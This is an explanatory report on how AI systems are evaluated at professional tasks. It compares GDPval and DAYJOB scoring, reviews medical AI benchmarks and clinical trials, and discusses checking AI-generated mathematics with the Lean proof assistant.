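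An earlier version of the scale placed professionals' work at about 1,000, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an entry in the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's July table puts GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on that earlier version and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. Those ratings imply expected scores against professionals of about 94% and 45%, whereas OpenAI's April figures were 84.9% and 67.3%. The gap between the two models is almost three times as large in the scores implied by the ratings as in the April figures. The two sets of results used different graders and may also have used different software to run the models, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

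### DAYJOB

Surge AI's test gives models less guidance and more to read than GDPval does. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 130 tasks that professionals wrote, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. In the table below, the GDPval column covers the 220 public tasks. The finance column covers the 50 public finance tasks, except in the first and last rows.

| Average per task | GDPval | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance |
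|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 220 | 50 | 80 |
| Words in the request | 337 | 49 | 81 |
| Files supplied | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Criteria in the rubric | 47.5 | 55.7 | 66.1 |
| Estimated hours for a professional | 6.7 | 13.6 | 16.6 |

The shortest healthcare request is "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M", meaning a morbidity and mortality meeting, where clinicians review cases that went badly. The model has to work out the rest from the folder. Much of the folder may be irrelevant, such as the maintenance and fire-drill records in one patient's chart, and some of it is out of date. In a finance task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later message from the chief financial officer, found only in a screenshot, raises it to 5.25%.

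Each model works as an agent with a command line, a file editor and a task list. It has up to six hours and cannot use the web or ask anyone questions. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges the work by opening the finished files, recalculating figures where necessary and marking each criterion as met or missed. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model with a reasoning setting, and gave each five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 11.6% and 21.5%, and the median configuration passed 0.6% and 2.5%. These results date from September 2026, before the release of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

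### A price in cents

In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client its first reports on the fictional Caldervane Emerging Markets Fund, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send them that day. The folder has 13 files, including the firm's pricing rules, price lists from several suppliers, reports from the accounting system and two emails.

Nobody had set up automatic share pricing for the new fund, so someone typed in ten prices by hand from Bloomberg screens attached to an email. The screen for Nerovexa shows a price of 261.200 ZAr, where the lower-case "r" means South African cents. The email's typed table gave the currency as ZAR, which means rand, and the accounting system recorded a share worth 2.612 rand as worth 261.2. A holding worth about $260,000 therefore appears in the reports as $26 million.

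Finding the error requires comparing a screenshot with a table and knowing what one small letter means. The request doesn't mention prices at all. The rubric has 20 criteria, and the model must do more than spot the error:

- It must calculate that the reports overstate the holding by about $25.7 million.
- It must recommend holding the reports until someone corrects the price.
- It must notice that a Saudi government bond has a price from the wrong supplier, and that typing prices by hand is a weakness in the firm's controls.
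- It must not raise a false alarm about another company, whose price looks odd after a share split but is correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol found two breaches of the pricing rules, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It did not flag the Nerovexa price, and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them. The recommendation was right, but a colleague who relied on it would have fixed the two small errors and then sent the client reports with an error nearly 200 times as large.

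### Why so few attempts pass

A strict pass is hard partly because small chances of failure add up. If a model has a 98% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, and the criteria are independent, it passes 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 36% of attempts. At 97% it passes 22%, and at 99% it passes 61%.

The leader's results for easier pass marks don't fit the interpretation that its work is nearly perfect with an occasional slip. That interpretation could explain the 24.7% pass rate on its own, since a success rate of 97.2% per criterion would produce it on a task with 50 criteria.

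| Criteria needed to pass | Predicted for 50 independent criteria | Claude Opus 5.5, healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one | 60% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The leader met fewer than 90% of the criteria on more than a third of its attempts. If its misses were independent, almost every attempt would have met at least 90%, so the misses are concentrated in certain attempts. One likely reason is that some tasks are much harder than others.

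An early mistake can also make the final recommendation wrong, even if every later calculation is correct. In a task about whether to outsource the printing of cheques, Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments such as payroll as printed cheques. It therefore used a figure of 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138, and recommended outsourcing, which would have cost more than printing them in-house.

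Lowering the pass mark makes the test less harsh, but it also lets serious mistakes through because every criterion has the same weight. In the Caldervane task, a model that misses only one of the 20 criteria still scores 95%, and Finley and colleagues point out that the missed criterion could be the decision on when to release the reports.

### How both results can be right

OpenAI reported in April that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3% wins or ties on GDPval, but in September the model failed every attempt at DAYJOB. Both results can be accurate because the tests differ in what they give the model and how they score it.

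A GDPval request explains what to produce and often how. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. They also found that models won less often on longer tasks, and DAYJOB's tasks are about twice as long as GDPval's.

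The scoring rule also matters. In a comparison, a model can win with flawed work if the professional's is more flawed, and nobody marks the professional's work against a list of requirements. If two people had written memos on the Caldervane reports and both had missed the currency error, a grader might well have preferred the clearer memo, but neither would have passed DAYJOB. A correct but badly formatted spreadsheet can also lose a comparison.

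The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval tasks. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put less work into each product. But on DAYJOB, Astra passed about seven times as often as Sol in healthcare and four times as often in finance. It also led by 31% to 27% on GDP.pdf, a Surge test of reasoning about long documents that requires strict passes too. A buyer who looked only at the GDPval comparisons would have chosen Sol, which was much less likely to get everything right on DAYJOB.

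The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, contrasts even more sharply with GDPval. It was released in October 2025, a month after GDPval. Finley and colleagues cite a best result of 2.5% of projects automated, while the best model on GDPval won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% is useful for comparing the tests but not for measuring current ability.

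### Testing DAYJOB

The most important missing result is how professionals would score under the strict rule. Finley and colleagues don't report this, so nobody knows whether 24.7% is far below what a competent accountant or clinician would score or close to it. A professional who met each of 50 criteria 98% of the time would fail almost two attempts in three. A professional given the same files also wouldn't know which traps the rubric writers had set. Reviewers checked that each task could be solved from the files, but that doesn't show that a typical professional would meet every criterion.

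The instructions also tell the agent to produce its best work without asking for clarification, whereas a good analyst who was unsure about a price would call the person who entered it.

Some criteria are debatable, and under a strict rule missing one is enough to fail an attempt. In the Caldervane task, the rubric requires the model to recommend holding the reports until the price is corrected, so the model fails if it recommends holding them until someone confirms whether the price is in cents or rand. The distinction is reasonable, because confirming the unit doesn't change the figure in the reports. But many managers would accept either recommendation, since anyone who confirmed that the price was in cents would presumably correct it.

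Another weakness is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, comes from the same family as the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5. The judge has to cite evidence for every verdict, which leaves less room for favouritism than a simple preference would. Being a Claude model also didn't guarantee success, since Claude Sonnet 5 passed none of its healthcare attempts. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the leader's 13-point lead in healthcare, but it could explain the 2.4-point lead in finance. Artificial Analysis takes more care over this in one of its own tests of office work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, that test draws its judges from a panel of three models made by different companies, to reduce bias towards any one family.

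Ordinary mistakes by the judge may matter more than bias. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, it will fail 39% of perfect attempts at a task with 50 criteria. A judge can also wrongly pass criteria, as the judges in the reward experiments did when they accepted half-met ones. Finley and colleagues don't report how often the DAYJOB judge agrees with human experts, so the net effect of its mistakes on the scores is unknown.

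Surge also sells expert data to AI developers, and a test that the best models fail is good advertising for that data. OpenAI has the opposite interest because it sells some of the models that GDPval measures, although a competitor's model came first at launch. In Surge's favour, it has published all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the finance tasks with their rubrics, so critics can check them. Publishing the tasks also risks future models being trained on them, though Surge asks developers not to do this.

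### Preferred, expert or safe to send

"Is office work at expert level?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence is different for each.

Models usually perform clearly specified office tasks at expert level, if that means graders like a model's work at least as much as one professional's. OpenAI's figures from April 2026 support this, although the graders are unknown. OpenAI had accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied to write tasks, so the models' work was compared with that of people it considered unusually well qualified.

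If expert level means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which the 2024 definition of a specialised generalist requires, neither test can show whether a model has reached it. A result of 84.9% wins or ties doesn't put a model at the 85th percentile, because the figure includes ties and averages over occupations. A model could reach it by beating every professional in most fields and losing to every professional in the rest. Disagreement between graders distorts the figure further. To find a model's percentile, researchers would need to have many professionals do the same task and then rank the model's work among theirs. GDPval has only one professional's work for each task, and DAYJOB has no scores for professionals.

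AI office work is not at expert level if that means someone could send it to a client or act on it without reading it. When GPT-5 lost a comparison on GDPval, other experts rated its work. They rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another quarter unfit for use. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic share of all its work was no more than about 2%. That rate is low for drafts that somebody will check, but high for a hospital that acts on hundreds of documents a day without checking them.

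One DAYJOB task shows such a mistake. An urgent-care clinician asks the model to interpret some blood tests before sending a patient home with steroids for Bell's palsy, a usually harmless facial weakness. The chart mentions neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a blood vessel problem, then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found it reasonable to send the patient home. A clinician who read the reply without returning to the chart would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

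Having to check the work also removes most of the time that a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task when a professional tries a model once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time needed to review its work, *w* is the probability that the work is good enough, and *H* is the time the professional would take alone. On GDPval, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as a person. With *w* at 39%, *T* is 360 minutes, so a professional who used GPT-5 and checked its work would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

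If *w* rises to 84.9% and the other figures stay the same, the speed-up is 2.3. Even a model whose work was always good enough would reach only 3.6 if someone still had to review it. The estimate also leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

The same problem affects the price of work that passes DAYJOB. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $7.10 in healthcare and $11.47 in finance. About one in four attempts passed, so each pass cost about $29 in healthcare and $48 in finance. That is very cheap for work that would take a professional around two days, but the employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had passed.

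## Medical AI, from examination scores to patients

Researchers have tested AI in more ways in medicine than in most other professions, and a few studies have followed patients to see whether they did better. Language models now outscore doctors on several written tests, but the evidence that the models improve patients' health is much weaker.

### From licensing questions to HealthBench

The first widely used tests were multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, on which GPT-4 scored about 90% in 2023. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, consider such tests saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of medicine. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, whereas a patient may not mention an important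 symptom.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses open-ended conversations instead. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The tested model writes the next reply in a conversation, and a judge model scores the reply, deducting points for harmful statements.

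At launch, OpenAI compared its models' replies with doctors' own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that doctors could improve the replies of September 2024 models by editing them, but that by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without that help.

Scores on the original test then rose from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5, according to figures OpenAI published in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, scored only 58.3 in September 2026. Most of this apparent decline probably comes from a change in scoring. Long replies meet more criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). If GPT-5's replies averaged about 3,500 characters, this rule would have lowered its score to roughly Astra's.

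The table gives adjusted scores for three recent models. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the more difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

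OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is near a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between frontier models are weak evidence of their quality. The choice of judge alone can change a score by more than recent progress has. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to mark an OpenAI model that GPT-4.1 had already marked, and the score rose by 6.9 points on HealthBench and 11.6 on HealthBench Hard. On criteria that doctors had also marked, Gemma agreed with individual doctors slightly better than they agreed with one another. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when each judge looks reliable.

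An average score also hides bad replies, and a patient who gets only one reply may get a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the models available at HealthBench's launch scored about a third lower in the worst case, and that they were unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

HealthBench Professional, a benchmark released in April 2026, covers work that clinicians might give a model: consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its conversations came from doctors who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that can search the medical literature, so most of its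 lead over the doctors came from the software around the model.

The doctors may have been at a disadvantage because they rarely write replies to be graded against a rubric, but a comparison without one had a similar result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those of other physicians, who again had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI ran both comparisons and sells the winning models, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that the best models now write medical advice at least as well as a typical doctor.

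### MAI-DxO on difficult cases

In HealthBench the conversation so far is fixed and the model only has to reply. A doctor making a diagnosis also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a test of these decisions from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published because they were difficult and instructive.

The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case answers the questions, but reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model invents a plausible result, since "not available" would hint that the test was unnecessary. Physicians checked 508 of these answers and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Another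 model judges the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost at an American hospital.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, investigated a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, investigated poisons available in a hospital, including hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

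| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's headline claim was that its system diagnosed four times as accurately as doctors. Most of that lead came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel mainly cut the cost, by more than two-thirds, at about the same accuracy.

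The comparison with doctors is weak. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They had no colleagues to consult, and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines or any other online source because the answers are published online. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist without being expected to name it. The 19.9% therefore describes generalists working alone from memory and reasoning, and hospitals don't solve such cases that way. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether a system with both a generalist's range and a specialist's depth should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. Only a comparison with the team would fairly test whether the system is superhuman at diagnosis.

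Even with a better comparison group, the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious illness, and a system detects 85% of those cases but raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients. It would find eight or nine real cases and send about 50 people for unnecessary tests.

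### Members of the public with a chatbot

Good advice is useful only if people describe their problem well and act on the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem, then had to name a condition that could explain it and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

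When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Diagnostic accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when people used the models than when the models worked alone. Participants often left out important details, and when a model suggested several conditions, they did not reliably pick the right one. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how badly real people would do. Developers therefore can't replace this kind of trial with a cheaper one that uses simulated patients.

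The main weakness is that the participants were acting. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels, and may describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The models also date from 2024. OpenAI's panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than older models to fail to ask for missing information, and this should narrow the gap. How much it does so matters because, by OpenAI's estimate, over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

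### A decision aid in Kenyan clinics

A clinician should be better than a member of the public at describing symptoms and judging advice. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a section of a patient's record, GPT-4o reads it in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

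*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to an AI decision support tool, and the rest worked without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits, respectively. These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%, so they applied a demanding standard.

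The study has several weaknesses:

- The raters saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care.
- When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.
- Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their peers in acting on its warnings. In the first month, before this began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The later effect is that of the tool and the coaching together.
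- OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the raters.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### The trials of 2026

Several teams published randomised trials in 2026. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by AMIE, an experimental Google model, with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helped in diagnosing kidney disease. A third team returned to Penda and recorded what happened to patients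 after they left the clinic.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

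Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helps patients recover.

The trial also did not show that the tool is useless. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a computer program in a clinic where 98% of patients do well anyway. Their estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

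The tool did improve the records again. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of them found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model. However, the tool did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever.

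Notes could be better while recoveries stay similar if most errors in primary care do little harm within two weeks. A child with a viral cough usually recovers whether or not a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Some errors could still cause harm later, for example by encouraging antibiotic resistance or leaving high blood pressure untreated, and a 14-day trial would miss those effects.

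The trial may also have underestimated the benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before and remembered what it had flagged. Penda already audits its clinicians' work regularly, and a clinic with lower standards would have more errors to prevent. Independent trials in such clinics would be more informative than another at Penda.

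### Whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes

Penda's safety case depends on the clinician making the final decision. That protects patients only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad, and two sets of Penda records suggest that they often can't or don't take the time to.

In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, the usual mistake must have been to disregard some or all of it.

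The opposite mistake, following bad advice, is more dangerous. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult by pressing a button. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, most often by recommending an inappropriate drug or leaving out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, so the human check failed 58% of the time, much more often than "the clinician makes every decision" suggests. Follow-up found that none of these patients came to harm. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases, so it probably did more good than harm overall.

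### Endoscopists who lost some of their skill

Clinical officers may miss a model's mistakes because they have less training than doctors. Working with AI may also weaken the skill that experienced specialists need to check it.

In colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without such software before and after the centres introduced it.

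The share of unaided colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop reflects lost skill, doctors examining 1,000 patients would miss adenomas in about 60 whose adenomas they would previously have found. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the explanation (Rogelberg, 2025).

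The study was observational, so it can't establish that the software caused the decline. Patients were not randomly assigned to unaided colonoscopies after the software arrived, and doctors may have used the software on those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The mix of patients matters because, in this study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. With age and sex accounted for, the odds of detection were still 31% lower after exposure to AI, but the analysis could not rule out other changes over the same period, such as busier clinics. A randomised study would have some endoscopists work with AI for several months and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

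Some evidence suggests that clinicians can also learn from AI. During the 2025 study at Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its warnings. Among those who couldn't, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. But the clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red response, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without the tool. In the trial published in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues still regarded loss of skill as an open question and called for research into designs that encourage clinicians to think for themselves.

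The colonoscopy software highlights areas on the screen while the doctor is looking, so it does part of the searching. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician has to think first. This difference could explain why one group appeared to get worse and the other better, though the two studies also measured different skills and differed in whether the AI was still running during the measurement.

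Any loss of skill would undermine the usual plan for using a fallible model safely, which is to have a doctor check it. If a model gives harmful advice in a share *h* of cases and clinicians catch a share *c* of it, the share of harmful advice that gets through is

*h*(1 − *c*)

In the 2024 Penda records, *h* was 7.8% and *c* was 42%, so harmful advice got through in about 4.6% of cases. A model that made half as many harmful recommendations would reduce this to 2.3% if clinicians stayed equally alert. If they came to trust the better model and stopped checking, the figure would be 3.9%, and most of the improvement would be lost.

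A hospital can detect this only if its doctors sometimes work without the AI, or if the hospital occasionally tests whether they catch a known error. The Polish researchers could measure a decline because their centres still performed some colonoscopies without the software. A hospital that used it for every patient would not notice the same decline until the software failed.

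## Checking results that exceed the experts: mathematics, cryptography and hurricanes

The professionals who graded GDPval's office work often disagreed, but each could have done the tasks they graded. In parts of mathematics and science, AI systems now produce results that no person had achieved, and someone still has to decide whether to believe them. A computer can check some of these results, specialists can study others, and a few, such as weather forecasts, turn out right or wrong within days.

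### Seven hundred manuscripts and a sign error

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made at least partial progress on about one in eleven.

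The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

A referee can spend months on one research paper, so human readers could not keep up with a release of this size. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that existed long before AI, because no mathematician can personally verify every result. The main attempt to remove this bottleneck is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that about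 45% of the OpenAI papers came with some Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, while Leech and colleagues, who count only complete certificates, put it at 42%.

A formal proof includes every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, while a proof on paper skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so even a wrong sign would normally lead to rejection.

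Until 2026 formal proof was too slow for routine use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Formal checking also finds mistakes that referees missed. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

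### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a statement written in code. A person still has to check that this statement means what the paper claims. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, since Lean will accept a valid proof of it. For example, any theorem about all numbers that are both odd and even is true, because there are no such numbers.

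A formal statement is easier to check when more of its vocabulary already exists in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that human experts have checked. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

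Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that a proof exists. The theorem is that a list of groups is complete, so if a wrong definition had dropped a real group from the list, the theorem would have been false and no proof would exist. This argument doesn't work for every theorem, and it is weakest where a wrong definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and estimates that this is true of about 38. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume that it proves the main result.

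Even when a theorem is stated correctly, some technical checks remain. Lean lets a programmer assume a claim without proving it, so a reader has to ask for the list of assumptions behind a theorem. Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk, because both programs would have to share the fault.

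These checks don't require rediscovering the proof, and an expert can often do them in far less time than it takes to referee a paper. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later the tests were still incomplete for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Too few people are willing to do the checking, and having 722 papers to check at once makes the shortage worse.

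Speed could also damage the libraries that later checks depend on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery but that a rushed one would probably do lasting harm. For instance, a subtly wrong definition in a shared library would change the meaning of every theorem that used it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

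### The Yang–Mills committee

Later in October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without such a proof, which is half of what the Clay Mathematics Institute requires for a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

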